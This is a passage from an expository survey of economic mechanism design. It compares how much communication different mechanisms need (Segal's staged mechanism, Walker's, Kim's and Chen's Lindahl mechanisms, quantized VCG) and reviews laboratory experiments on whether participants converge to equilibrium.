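How tight these limits are depends on D. In the market example, V is 3 and D is 4, so the mechanism uses 18 numbers, while the market mechanism described earlier used four. With 1,000 consumers and 100 goods, V is 99,000, but the nD term alone is almost 100 million if everyone names a complete allocation. Segal points out that each agent can instead name only the part it cares about. If each consumer names only their own bundle, which takes 100 numbers, the total falls to 298,000. Reiter and Reichelstein's construction for markets uses even fewer, only about L/(n − 1) more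 than V.

Segal's mechanism is most useful when no special construction is available and the budget sets take much longer to describe than a single alternative. In economies with a private good that everyone wants, its equilibrium messages contain no more information than a verifying message. The extra length comes from repetition and from messages that agents never send in equilibrium.

### Asking about one alternative at a time

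If utilities need not be concave, V is infinite for efficient division, and every one-stage Nash mechanism needs infinitely many numbers. Segal avoids this with a mechanism that runs in stages:

1. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each name an alternative, and every agent sends a whole number. If the three alternatives are the same and all the numbers are 1, the mechanism chooses that alternative.
2. If exactly one agent dissents, it becomes the challenger. It proposes another alternative publicly and names a further one, y, in secret.
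3. The others among agents 1, 2 and 3 see the proposal but not who made it. Each lists all the agents whose budget sets contain it. If the lists agree, the challenger gets its proposal if it is on the list, and the original alternative stands if it is not. If the lists disagree, the challenger gets y.

If more than one agent dissents at the start, a modulo game decides who chooses the outcome.

When the goal is efficiency, every list must name at least one agent. Suppose three agents each value x units at x², and they agree on 3 units each with no payments, so each nets 9. If agent 1 instead took all 9 units, worth 81, and paid 27 to each of the others, everyone would net 27. Any agent named in the lists for this proposal could challenge successfully and gain. If the lists disagreed, a challenger could get whatever it liked. Equal shares are therefore not an equilibrium.

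Giving agent 1 all 9 units with those payments is efficient, and it can be an equilibrium. If agent 2 proposes to take all the units and pay the others 20 each, it would net 41, but agents 1 and 3 would drop from 27 to 20. Agents 1 and 3 can list themselves and leave out agent 2, so the challenge fails. In general, the agents can support an efficient alternative by listing, for each proposal, everyone who does not prefer it, and efficiency guarantees that this list is never empty.

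The agents name at most five alternatives: three at the start, then the challenger's proposal and y. They also send at most 4n⌈log₂ n⌉ bits. For a divisible good and money, an alternative consists of n quantities with a fixed total and n payments that add up to zero, so 2(n − 1) numbers describe it. Five alternatives take 10(n − 1) numbers, which is 20 for three agents, however irregular their value functions are. In equilibrium nobody challenges, so the agents only have to agree on one alternative.

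The lower bound for one-stage mechanisms still applies to complete strategies, because a strategy has to specify a list for every possible proposal, and together those lists describe all the budget sets. But the agents answer only one proposal, so they never have to announce their complete strategies. Even in a simple game where play takes at most 10 bits, complete strategies can take up to 1,023 bits, one for each point at which an agent might have to choose a bit.

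This also reduces communication when there are finitely many alternatives. The following table gives the approximate number of bits needed to implement efficiency with three agents, 1,000 alternatives and any strict rankings.

| Method | Total bits |
|---|---|
| Canonical mechanism, with three rankings per agent | 76,800 |
| Two rankings per agent | 51,200 |
| Two sets of alternatives per agent | 6,000 |
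| Budget sets from two agents | 3,200 |
| Verification by an oracle | 1,600 |
| Mechanism in stages | At most 74 |

The mechanism in stages covers fewer rules than the one-stage version. It works only for rules that count an alternative as desirable unless some group could make all its members better off by using a proposal open to that group. The mechanism can then check the lists one proposal at a time, by requiring them to include a member of every group that could use the proposal. Exact and approximate efficiency, stable matching and the absence of envy all have this form.

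### Whether prices are for incentives or for information

Segal concludes from two cases that the need to reveal prices comes from dispersed information, not from incentives. Honest agents who each know only their own type must reveal supporting prices or budget sets, however many stages the mechanism has. But if agents are selfish and all know the whole environment, a mechanism in stages can work without revealing prices. This conclusion differs from economists' usual justification for prices, which is the need to motivate selfish people.

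Budget sets still provide the incentives in Segal's mechanism, since agent 2's challenge fails only because the others would leave agent 2 off their lists. But everyone can predict those lists, so nobody has to announce the sets in advance. This requires agents 1, 2 and 3 to know how everyone else ranks every alternative, which is the kind of knowledge Hayek thought no single person could have. When agents are selfish and know only their own types, they still have to reveal prices to reach an efficient division, and the mechanism in stages does not remove this requirement.

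### The objection to integer and modulo games

All these general mechanisms use a contest over numbers to eliminate unwanted equilibria. In some versions, called *integer games*, agents may send any whole number and the highest wins, so nobody has a best choice. Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, calls such constructions "tail-chasing." He shows that if the planner may use any mechanism, including these, and preferences satisfy a basic condition, every social choice rule can be implemented under the weak assumption that agents avoid dominated messages. Jackson attributes the strength of this result to the mechanisms' questionable features.

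A modulo game uses only finitely many numbers, but agents can then randomise, which the proof of Maskin's theorem doesn't cover. Suppose each of the three agents with square-root value functions demands all 9 units and all the money, and picks its number at random. Each wins with probability 1/3 whatever number it sends, so none can gain by changing its message, and this is an equilibrium in randomised messages. The good creates an average value of (6 + 12 + 12)/3 = 10 instead of 18.

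Segal sets the objection aside because the numbers in a modulo game take few bits. That is a good reason to ignore them when measuring message size, but it doesn't make the prediction of equilibrium play more convincing. The market and public-goods mechanisms described earlier avoid the problem by using prices and fines to remove unwanted equilibria.

*Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general answer for rules that select a single outcome. If the planner can use lotteries and payments, monotonicity is necessary and sufficient for a mechanism with finitely many messages to implement the rule, even when agents randomise. The mechanism uses no integer or modulo game. The payments can be as small as the planner likes, and nobody makes any in equilibrium. But finitely many messages can produce only finitely many outcomes, so such a mechanism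 cannot always produce the exact division of 9 units that the rule selects if that division varies continuously with the agents' types.

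## Whether agents can reach the equilibrium: stability and experiments

In Walker's mechanism, three agents get the efficient level of flood protection if they request 5/3, 2/3 and 5/3. Each agent knows only its own value function, but the right requests depend on all three functions. Economists have two reasons to expect agents to find them anyway.

One possible explanation of how agents reach the equilibrium is that they know one another's value functions. Each can then solve for the equilibrium and send its own part of the solution, provided it expects the others to do the same. The objection is that this assumes away most of the problem, because an agent who knows its neighbours' entire value functions already has the infinite-dimensional information that short messages were supposed to make unnecessary.

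The other reason to expect equilibrium is that it is the rest point of an adjustment process. Agents start with any messages, see what the others sent, and revise their own. If they ever stop revising, each message is a best reply to the others, so the messages are a Nash equilibrium. Agents need to know only their own value functions for this, but play may never come to rest, and an agent who realises that the others are adjusting may prefer not to send its best reply. Suppose agents 2 and 3 always reply honestly, while agent 1 responds as if its a were 4 instead of 5. If play settles, the level is about 3.67 and agent 1's price is 0.33, so agent 1 nets 10.39 instead of 8.

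Most research on stability sets this kind of manipulation aside and asks whether agents who simply respond to past messages would reach the equilibrium.

### Why play diverges in Walker's mechanism

In the flood protection example, the best replies are

m₁ = 3 − 2m₂,

m₂ = 4 − 2m₃,

m₃ = 5 − 2m₁.

If agent 2's request is too high by some amount, agent 1's next request will be too low by twice that amount. Suppose each agent starts 1/3 above its equilibrium request and then replies to the previous round:

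| Round | Requests | Level of protection | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1, 2) | 5 | 22.5 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | (3, 2, 3) | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, −2, −1) | −4 | Impossible |

The agents start close to the maximum gain of 24, but two rounds later the gain is zero. From other starting points, the prices diverge. If the first requests are (2, 1, 1), the level stays at 4, but after three rounds agent 1's price is −7 and agent 2's is 10, when they should be 1 and 2.

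Taking smaller steps toward the best reply slows the growth of price errors but doesn't stop it. If each agent moves only halfway to its best reply, errors in the level shrink by half each round, but errors in the prices grow by about 32 percent. Van Essen and colleagues credit Kim's 1987 doctoral thesis with showing that Walker's mechanism is unstable under any plausible adjustment.

### What stability adds to the message

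The difficulty extends well beyond Walker's design. An equilibrium is *locally stable* if play returns to it after a small disturbance. Jordan's 1986 paper *Instability in the implementation of Walrasian allocations* showed that no game form satisfying certain regularity conditions can implement Walrasian allocations with equilibria that are always locally stable, even if stability is required only in economies with a single Walrasian allocation. Kim's thesis extended this result to public goods.

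Jordan (1982) found that local stability requires more communication than equilibrium alone (*The informational requirements of local stability in decentralized allocation mechanisms*, a working paper published in 1987). An equilibrium message depends on marginal values at a single point, so two economies can have the same equilibrium message even if demand responds differently to prices in each. Agents near the equilibrium need to move towards it, and the right direction can depend on those responses.

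With one good, the planner only needs to know that demand falls when the price rises. With several goods, raising the price of one can raise or lower demand for the others, and adjusting each price according to the shortage of that good may never lead to equilibrium. Newton's method avoids this by using the slopes of demand to predict the effect of every price change. With 4 goods there are 3 relative prices, so the planner needs 3 total excess demands and 9 slopes. With 100 goods it needs 99 excess demands and 9,801 slopes.

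Some of this information is unnecessary for local stability. According to *Locally Stable Price Mechanisms*, another 1982 paper by Jordan, a variant called the "orthogonal Newton method" uses the least information about excess demand, measured by dimension. *On the local convergence of economic mechanisms* (1986) describes how a planner can use approximate information about the economy near the equilibrium to modify a decentralised process.

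### Contractive mechanisms

A planner who knows something about the agents' preferences in advance can get stability with much shorter messages. Healy and Mathevet (2012) look for *contractive* mechanisms, in which best replies bring any two lists of messages closer together by at least a fixed percentage. A sufficient test is to add up how strongly each number an agent sends responds to each number the others send, ignoring signs. If the total always stays below some limit less than 1, the mechanism is contractive. In the flood protection example, the total for Walker's mechanism is 2.

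A contractive mechanism has exactly one equilibrium, and agents converge to it if they keep choosing their best reply to the previous round. Healy and Mathevet prove that agents also converge under many other rules, as long as they eventually ignore the distant past. For example, they may choose their best reply to the average of the last five rounds, a rule that fit behavior well in one of Healy's experiments.

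One number per agent is not enough for a contractive Lindahl mechanism. Suppose agent 2 raises its request by 1, which raises agent 1's price by d. The prices must add up to 6, so agent 3's price falls by d. Since marginal values fall by 1 per unit, agent 1 wants d fewer units and agent 3 wants d more. Both also want to cancel agent 2's extra unit, so agent 1 cuts its request by 1 + d and agent 3 by 1 − d, for a total of 2 regardless of d. Healy and Mathevet prove the general result for smooth mechanisms and a sufficiently wide range of types.

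With a second number, the prices need to add up to the cost only in equilibrium, so an agent's request can lower everyone else's price at once. The others then have a reason to want more protection, which offsets their wish to cancel the increase. In Healy and Mathevet's mechanism for public goods, where the second number is a guess about a neighbour's request, the level is the average of the requests rᵢ. With suitable constants, the best requests in the flood protection example are

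r₁ = (9 + r₂ + r₃)/5,

r₂ = (12 + r₁ + r₃)/5,

r₃ = (15 + r₁ + r₂)/5.

The equilibrium requests are 3.5, 4 and 4.5, which give a level of 4 and prices of 1, 2 and 3. If every request starts 1 unit too high, each is 0.4 too high after one round and 0.16 too high after two. After eight rounds the error is below 0.001, and the agents have sent 48 numbers.

Three agents send six numbers per round, compared with three in Walker's mechanism. Healy and Mathevet's stable market mechanism also needs six, compared with four for the market mechanism with the shortest messages. In both market mechanisms, an agent's trade is its request minus the average of the others' requests. If the others all raise their requests by 1, the agent can keep its trade unchanged by raising its own by 1. The stable version therefore needs only small price effects, and Healy and Mathevet keep them small.

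The planner must know limits on how fast marginal values fall. The constants in the example guarantee convergence if every agent's marginal value falls by between 0.5 and 2 per unit. Healy and Mathevet show that some limit is unavoidable. If an agent's marginal value fell by only 0.01 per unit, a price increase of 0.1 would reduce the quantity it wanted by 10 units, and no fixed mechanism can remain stable under reactions of every size. Healy and Mathevet also assume quasilinear utility. With K goods whose values add up, agents can use the mechanism separately for each good, which takes 2nK numbers, but the mechanism can become unstable if the goods affect one another's value.

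### Kim's and Chen's designs

In Kim's mechanism, each agent sends a request and a prediction of the level, and agent i's price falls by 1 for each extra unit that another agent requests. Kim proved that play converges if agents continuously adjust their messages in the direction that raises their own utility.

Convergence is less certain if agents jump to their best replies. In the experiment by Van Essen and colleagues, marginal values fell by 2 per unit, and errors under best replies would shrink by about 18 percent a round on average. In the flood protection example, marginal values fall by 1 per unit, and by the same calculation, errors would grow by about 15 percent a round.

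Chen's mechanism uses the same two numbers but a different payment rule. It multiplies the effect of others' messages on an agent's price by a constant γ. Each agent also pays for its own prediction errors and, with weight δ, for everyone else's. If γ and δ are large enough, the mechanism is *supermodular*, meaning that when some agents raise their numbers, the others have more reason to raise theirs.

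Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1990 that adaptive play in a supermodular game ends up between the lowest and the highest equilibrium. Healy and Mathevet point out that this result may rule out very little. Suppose two agents can each send any number from −100 to 100, and each one's best reply is twice the other's message, or the nearest limit if that falls outside the range. The equilibria are −100, 0 and 100 for both, so the theorem allows play to end anywhere in the range. If play starts near 0, any error doubles each round until the agents reach a limit. Chen's mechanism avoids this problem because it is contractive under the same restrictions that make it supermodular, as Van Essen showed.

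### Experiments with one number per agent

Two early experiments used mechanisms in which each agent sends one number. In *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, Chen and Plott (1996) studied a mechanism that penalizes agents for sending requests far from the average of the others' requests. Four groups of five Caltech students each played about 25 paid rounds with a weak penalty (γ = 1) and about 25 with a strong one (γ = 100). Two groups started with the strong penalty.

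| | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum gain | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Rounds with the efficient level | 28% | 47% |
| Messages that matched the equilibrium | 38% | 80% |
| Messages that were best replies to the previous round | 40% | 80% |

The penalty changed the messages much more than it changed the total gain, partly because refunds to other students offset the penalties in the total.

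It is hard to tell from these results why the stronger penalty worked. It increased the loss from a mistake, but it also changed the best replies. For one type of student, the best reply at γ = 1 was to cut the request by 0.77 for every unit that anyone else added, while at γ = 100 it was to raise the request by 0.20. The equilibrium was also easier to find at γ = 100, because everyone's equilibrium message was 1, while at γ = 1 the equilibrium messages ranged from −1 to 3.

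In 1998 Chen and Tang compared the Groves-Ledyard mechanism, with the same two penalties, to Walker's mechanism in groups of five that played for 100 rounds. Groves-Ledyard with the strong penalty came closest to the efficient level and was the most stable, followed by Groves-Ledyard with the weak penalty and then Walker's mechanism. All three use one number per agent, so message length cannot explain the ranking. The Groves-Ledyard mechanism can be stable with one number because it isn't designed to produce Lindahl allocations.

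Healy and Mathevet calculate that with Chen and Tang's value functions, the Groves-Ledyard mechanism is contractive when γ is at least 30, but supermodular only when γ is at least 80. They report that play in experiments, including one by Arifovic and Ledyard in 2011, did not converge at γ = 1, converged very slowly at 10, and converged rapidly at 30 and above. This suggests that convergence does not require supermodularity. The slow convergence at 10 is harder to explain, since the mechanism is not contractive there.

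Convergence began to slow again at γ = 260. The flood protection example shows how too strong a penalty slows convergence. At γ = 3, each agent's best request doesn't depend on the others' requests, so the agents reach equilibrium in one round. At γ = 100, agents care mostly about matching one another, and an error they all share shrinks by only about 4 percent a round.

### Three Lindahl mechanisms in the laboratory

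Van Essen and colleagues compared the mechanisms of Walker, Kim and Chen. Nine groups of three students at the University of Arizona used each mechanism for 40 rounds. The students knew only their own value functions, but they could see all earlier messages and use a calculator to test possible ones. The efficient level was 9 units, with a total gain of 243. These are averages over the last 20 rounds:

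| | Walker | Kim | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per agent | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average distance of requests from equilibrium | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Average distance of payments from Lindahl payments | 97 | 30 | 408 |
| Gain from the public good | 63 (26%) | 187 (77%) | 190 (78%) |
| Budget surplus or deficit | 0 | 48 | 971 |
| Participants worse off than without the good | 29% | 5% | 40% |

Walker's mechanism did not converge, as the theory predicted. In the other two mechanisms, requests moved closer to equilibrium but stopped short of it, and no mechanism converged to the Lindahl payments.

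Chen's mechanism had the most accurate requests but by far the largest budget imbalances. Van Essen and colleagues count both surpluses and deficits as costs, since participants lose a surplus and outsiders must cover a deficit. By that measure, Kim's mechanism created a net gain of about 139, while Chen's imbalance was about five times the gain from the public good.

The imbalances were so large because the experiment used γ = 21 and δ = 8. If one participant requested 1 unit too little, everyone else's price rose by 21 per unit, adding 189 to the cost of 9 units. In Kim's mechanism, the same mistake added only 9. In Chen's mechanism, a participant whose prediction was off by 3 paid a penalty of 4.5, while each of the other two paid 36.

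The researchers also tried the smallest whole numbers that kept Chen's mechanism supermodular, γ = 9 and δ = 3. The imbalances were generally 10 to 30 percent smaller, but 68 percent of them still exceeded the maximum possible gain of 243. Requests also ended up farther from equilibrium than with the larger constants.

### Message length, penalties or stability

Stability best explains which mechanisms converged. Walker's mechanism and the Groves-Ledyard mechanism with a weak penalty are unstable, and neither converged. The stable mechanisms at least moved towards equilibrium. Longer messages matter mainly because a stable Lindahl mechanism needs a second number from each agent. With a stronger penalty, the Groves-Ledyard mechanism converged even though each agent reports only one number. Kim's and Chen's mechanisms both use two numbers per agent, but their results were very different.

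Stronger penalties usually helped participants get closer to equilibrium, partly by making the mechanism more stable. But how well participants did along the way depended more on the size of the penalties and price changes than on convergence. A planner who expects preferences to change often might therefore choose Kim's mechanism over Chen's, even though requests in Chen's were more accurate.

The evidence comes from groups of three or five people with quadratic value functions that stayed the same throughout. Two numbers per person would have fully described these functions, while each group in Kim's mechanism sent 240 numbers over 40 rounds. So the experiments show whether people can find an equilibrium by trial and error, but they don't show that doing so takes less communication than reporting a type. An indirect mechanism saves communication only if the value functions are complicated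 and people learn quickly.

### Guarantees for agents who learn

Hart and Mansour (2010) prove in *How Long to Equilibrium?* that no method can quickly find a Nash equilibrium in every game if players start out knowing only their own payoffs, because the number of bits they must exchange can grow exponentially with the number of players. That number grows only polynomially for a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. Agents can reach equilibrium much faster in contractive mechanisms because the designer chooses the game.

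Sinha and Anastasopoulos have since designed contractive mechanisms for markets and public goods in which agents exchange messages only with their neighbours on a network. These mechanisms have the same kind of convergence guarantee as Healy and Mathevet's.

Such a guarantee applies only if people learn the way the theorem assumes. Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima designed a mechanism in which agents can find the equilibrium by repeatedly ruling out bad messages. In theory many kinds of learning lead there, but Healy and Mathevet report that participants in a laboratory test did not move towards the equilibrium over 14 rounds. Even in experiments with the VCG mechanism, where telling the truth is a dominant strategy, some participants settled on undesirable equilibria. This can happen because another message may do just as well as the truthful one against what the others are sending.

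Van Essen and Walker's price-and-quantity mechanism, described earlier, at least limits the damage if agents don't converge. *A mechanism requesting prices and quantities may increase the provision* (Alberti and Mantilla, 2025) studies this mechanism for a public project that participants value differently, and finds that it may increase provision.

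## What can be saved when utilities are private information

The short mechanisms for markets and public goods rely on Nash equilibrium, so agents must either know one another's utility functions or find the equilibrium by trial and error. VCG requires neither, but agents must report their whole utility functions. If agents may have any concave utility function, no mechanism with a single round of finite messages combines dominant strategies with exact efficiency. A planner can still shorten the messages by accepting a small loss of value, spreading the communication over several rounds, or relying on a few agents who know more than the rest.

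### Why dominant strategies require the whole curve

Suppose agents 1 and 2 share the 9 units, and each sends one message without seeing the other's. The messages can take any form, but each agent must have a dominant strategy and the division must always be efficient.

These requirements almost determine the payments. Under *Groves payments*, each agent receives the value that the others report for the chosen outcome, minus an amount that its own message cannot affect. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that only mechanisms with such payments combine dominant strategies with efficient outcomes. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, extended the result to smaller sets of types that are "smoothly connected", as every convex set is. The result therefore covers concave utility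 functions, which form a convex set because any weighted average of two concave functions is concave.

For convex sets, we can prove this by holding agent 2's message fixed and changing agent 1's function gradually from u to w, so that at stage t it is (1 − t)u + tw. At each stage agent 1 picks the best outcome available, so a small change in t affects its net utility only through the change in its function. Net utility therefore rises at the rate w(x) − u(x), where x is the quantity agent 1 receives. Efficiency determines x, and if several divisions are efficient, the choice among them doesn't affect the total change. So agent 1's net utility changes by the same amount between u and w in every such mechanism, including VCG. The payments can therefore differ from VCG payments only by an amount that doesn't depend on agent 1's type.

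With two agents, agent 1 must therefore pay

P(x) = c − v₂(9 − x)

for x units, where c doesn't depend on agent 1's message. The formula has to hold for every x, because for every x some type of agent 1 should receive exactly that quantity. An example is a type with a high, constant marginal value up to x units and no use for more.

Agent 2's message alone determines this price schedule. If agent 2 sent the same message for two functions v₂ and w₂, agent 1 would face the same prices, so the two functions could differ only by a constant. Both are zero at zero, so they would be identical. Agent 2's message must therefore reveal its entire function, and so must agent 1's. Under a regularity condition that prevents agents from encoding many numbers in one, neither agent's message space can be finite-dimensional. Adding more agents doesn't change this, since the additional agents may have no use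 for the good.

For example, if agent 2's utility function is 4√y, Clarke's rule charges agent 1 a total of 12 − 4√(9 − x) for taking x of the 9 units, so 5 units cost 4. If agent 2 had no use for more than 5 units, agent 1 would pay nothing for the first 4 units and 0.94 for a fifth. Honest agents would need only a price and one quantity to verify an efficient division, so the extra message length here comes entirely from the need to give agents an incentive to report truthfully.

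The planner can avoid this result by knowing more about the types. If every function follows a formula with a few unknown constants, the price schedule has only those unknowns. Gaps between possible types can also help. Suppose Erika and Peter both want the planner's piano. Peter values it at either 0.2 or 0.8, and Erika values it at between 0.3 and 0.7. The planner can offer it to Peter at 0.5 and give it to Erika if he refuses. The outcome is always efficient, Peter has a dominant strategy, and Erika reports nothing. If Peter's value could be any number between 0 and 1, his price would have to equal Erika's value, so she would have to reveal it. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) covers type sets with such gaps and generalises Groves payments to find the efficient mechanism that raises the most revenue.

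### Reporting an approximate curve

A planner who accepts a small loss can run VCG on approximate reports. Suppose the mechanism accepts only certain functions, but every possible true function vᵢ has an accepted function v̂ᵢ within ε of it at every quantity. Each agent reports such a function. Let x̂ be the division that maximises the total reported value, and let x* be an efficient division. The true and reported totals of any division differ by at most nε, so

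Σvᵢ(x̂) ≥ Σv̂ᵢ(x̂) − nε ≥ Σv̂ᵢ(x*) − nε ≥ Σvᵢ(x*) − 2nε.

The mechanism therefore loses at most 2nε of the attainable value.

Agents also have little reason to report anything else. Let R(x) be the total value the others report for a division x. Under VCG payments, agent i's net utility is vᵢ(x) + R(x) minus a term it cannot affect. If x̂ now stands for the division that results when i reports v̂ᵢ, and another report would lead to y, then

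vᵢ(x̂) + R(x̂) ≥ v̂ᵢ(x̂) + R(x̂) − ε ≥ v̂ᵢ(y) + R(y) − ε ≥ vᵢ(y) + R(y) − 2ε.

No misreport can gain more than 2ε, whatever the others send.

In the simplest approximate report, each agent gives its utility at a few evenly spaced quantities, and the planner joins these values with straight lines. Suppose quantities run from 0 to 1 and the second derivative of utility never exceeds M in size. Over a segment of length h, the line is then off by at most Mh²/8, and a parabola can reach this error at the midpoint. If M = 1 and the allowed error is ε = 0.01, three segments are too few because the error could be 1/72, or about 0.014. Four segments reduce the maximum error to 1/128, or about 0.008. Four segments have five endpoints, but utility at quantity 0 is known to be zero, so each agent reports four numbers.

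If the whole good is worth at most 1 to each agent, 8 bits are enough to send each number rounded to a multiple of 0.004, and the total error stays below 0.01. Each agent then sends 32 bits. With three agents, the loss is at most 0.06 and the gain from lying is at most 0.02.

The planner needs some limit on how steep the functions are. Without one, the possible functions include, for each k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the first 1/k of the good and is flat after that. Any two of these differ by at least 1/2 at some quantity, so no finite list of accepted functions comes close to all of them.

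### How the number of bits grows

Four segments are enough for two decimal places, but the error shrinks only with the square of the segment length, so each further decimal place multiplies the number of segments by √10, or about 3.2. No encoding can avoid this growth. If we divide the range into K stretches and start from a function whose second derivative stays below a fixed negative number, we can add or leave out a small bump on each stretch, with a height proportional to 1/K², and the function remains concave. The K choices are independent, so a report precise enough to show which bumps are present takes at least K bits. An accuracy of ε therefore requires at least a constant times 1/√ε bits.

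With two goods whose values interact, the same construction has a grid of K² squares, each with room for a bump of about the same height. With d goods it has K^d cells. E. M. Bronshtein proved in 1976 that the number of bits does grow at this rate, in proportion to (1/ε)^(d/2), for concave functions of d goods with limited values and slopes.

| Goods | Growth in bits | Factor for each further decimal place |
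|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/ε)^(1/2) | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1/ε | 10 |
| 4 | (1/ε)² | 100 |
| 10 | (1/ε)⁵ | 100,000 |

Approximate reports are therefore practical for one or two goods but not for ten, unless the planner knows more about the utility functions. For example, if an agent's values for different goods add up, the agent can send a separate curve for each good, and ten goods take only about ten times as many bits as one. By comparison, each extra decimal place in a message of prices and quantities adds only a fixed number of bits.

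### Dividing the good into blocks

Rounding the reports makes truthfulness only approximately dominant, but it stays exactly dominant if the good is divided into discrete blocks instead. Ge and Berry (2019), in *Quantized VCG Mechanisms for Polymatroid Environments*, describe a mechanism that cuts a divisible resource into M equal blocks and runs VCG on whole blocks. Each agent sends M bids, one for the marginal value of each successive block. Because the mechanism never allocates part of a block, these M numbers are enough to compute the payments.

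With N agents, the mechanism achieves at least M/(M + N − 1) of the maximum value. Rounding every agent's share in the efficient division up to whole blocks uses at most M + N − 1 blocks and does not reduce the value. We can then remove the N − 1 blocks that add the least value. Because marginal values decline, these are the last blocks that some agents received. On average, they add no more than the blocks as a whole, so the remaining M blocks keep at least M/(M + N − 1) of the value.

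With three agents and four blocks, the mechanism guarantees 67 percent of the maximum total value. In the 9-unit example, each block contains 2.25 units. The best allocation gives one block to agent 1 and splits the other three between agents 2 and 3, for a total value of 17.49, or 97 percent of the maximum. With nine blocks, the mechanism can choose (1, 4, 4) exactly, although it guarantees only 82 percent. A guarantee of 99 percent would require 198 blocks, and therefore 198 bids from each agent.

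Networks with several capacity limits need more care. In one of Ge and Berry's examples, two agents share a resource of size 1, but neither can use more than 0.6. Agent 1 values each unit at 2 and agent 2 values each unit at 1, so the maximum total value is 1.6. If the planner cuts the resource into thirds, neither agent can use two blocks, so each gets one and the last is wasted. The total value is then 1, or 63 percent of the maximum instead of the guaranteed 75 percent. Ge and Berry avoid this problem by using enough blocks to preserve the structure of the constraints. They also consider rounding both the bids and the resource, which saves more bits but again leaves agents with only approximately dominant strategies.

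### What several rounds can do

In a one-round mechanism, agent 2 must supply a price for every quantity agent 1 might receive. If the agents first find the efficient division, the planner needs prices only for that division. But if agents can see earlier messages, truth-telling is rarely a dominant strategy. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) gives the example of a second-price auction in which bidders announce their bids in turn. Suppose the second bidder plans to bid 9 if the first bids 10, and 0 otherwise. If the first bidder's value is 10, bidding 11 is better than bidding truthfully, because the first bidder then wins at a price of 0 instead of 9.

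The second bidder's plan is strange because it doesn't correspond to any value for the object. An *ex post equilibrium* excludes such plans. It requires each agent's prescribed play to be best for every combination of the others' types, provided the others also play as prescribed. Agents still don't need to know anything about one another's types, but they need to trust one another to play as prescribed.

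Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, measure how many more bits agents need when they are selfish. In one example, agent 1 values an object at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and agent 2 values it at any number from 0 to 5. If they are honest, agent 1 can announce its value in two bits and agent 2 can announce who gets the object in one. No payments can make selfish agents follow this three-bit procedure honestly. The planner never learns agent 2's value, so agent 1 must face one fixed price for the object. If the price is 2.5 or less, agent 1 gains by claiming 4 when its value is 3 and agent 2's is 3.5. If the price is higher, agent 1 gains by claiming 1 when its value is 2 and agent 2's is 1.5. Five bits are enough, because agent 2 can use three bits to report which of five ranges contains its value.

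Efficient rules need little extra communication. Once the agents have found an efficient outcome, each reports its value for that outcome, and the planner pays each agent the sum of the others' reports, so every agent wants to maximise the total value. If each value takes γ bits to write down, the reports from n agents add only nγ bits. In the water example, after finding the division (1, 4, 4), the agents report values of 2, 8 and 8, and the planner pays them 16, 10 and 10.

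Saving communication this way is expensive, because the planner pays out 36 to create a value of 18. The planner can recover the money by using Clarke's payment rule instead. But then the agents must search four times instead of once, because they also have to find the best division with each of the three agents left out in turn.

Zhong and Angeli (2025), in *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks*, apply this idea to agents who search by exchanging data with their neighbours. With N agents, the network runs N + 1 optimisations, one with everybody and one without each agent. Each agent sends a central authority its proposed decision from every run in which it took part. The authority takes the median of the proposals, and the agents then report their costs at the chosen decisions. With three agents, each sends three decisions and three cost figures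 to the authority, but never a whole cost function. (The data that neighbours exchange during the search come on top of this.)

The mechanism approaches efficiency and truthfulness as the number of search steps grows. Agents may also be malicious, meaning that they like to raise one another's payments. However, Zhong and Angeli assume that an agent can cheat only by replacing its cost function with a false one, and that it then follows the search algorithm faithfully. They also require strongly convex costs, which rules out functions with flat or straight stretches.

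In ordinary VCG, agents can also send shorter reports in an ex post equilibrium. Rozen and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Ex-Post Equilibrium and VCG Mechanisms*, consider agents who report their values for only a few alternatives and treat all others as worthless. This is an ex post equilibrium if all agents use the same list of alternatives, the list includes each agent's favourite, and that favourite doesn't depend on the agent's type. In the water example, each agent's favourite is to get all 9 units, so the agents could report only their values for that, which are 6, 12 and 12. The total value is then 12 instead of 18. In general, such short reports can reduce the total value by a factor of up to n. If agents may have any valuations, even their favourites are unknown, and the only ex post equilibrium is to report every value truthfully, up to a constant.

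### When the payments are harder to compute than the outcome

Fadel and Segal's result for efficient rules doesn't extend to other goals. They prove that if honest agents can compute an outcome with b bits, and some payments make the rule truthful, then selfish agents need at most 2ᵇ − 1 bits, because that is enough to report their complete strategies for the original procedure in a single round. Fadel and Segal didn't know whether an ex post equilibrium could ever require close to that many bits.

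Two papers independently answered this question in December 2020. *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which Bob knows a string of n bits and Alice has one of 4n types. Alice's type narrows the possible outcomes to two neighbouring ones, i and i + 1, and Bob's ith bit may decide between them. If both are honest, they need only about log n bits, because Alice can send her type and Bob can then announce the outcome. To make Alice truthful, the payments for outcomes i and i + 1 must differ by about 2ⁱ if Bob's ith bit is 1, and by almost nothing if it is 0. Together, the payments for the different outcomes encode Bob's whole string in binary, so any truthful mechanism needs a number of bits proportional to n.

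Dobzinski and Ron (2020), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, find a similar gap even for an efficient rule. In their auction of identical units, k bits are enough to find the efficient allocation, but computing the payments takes a number of bits exponential in k. This is consistent with Fadel and Segal's bound of nγ extra bits, because the values in such an auction can take exponentially many bits to write down.

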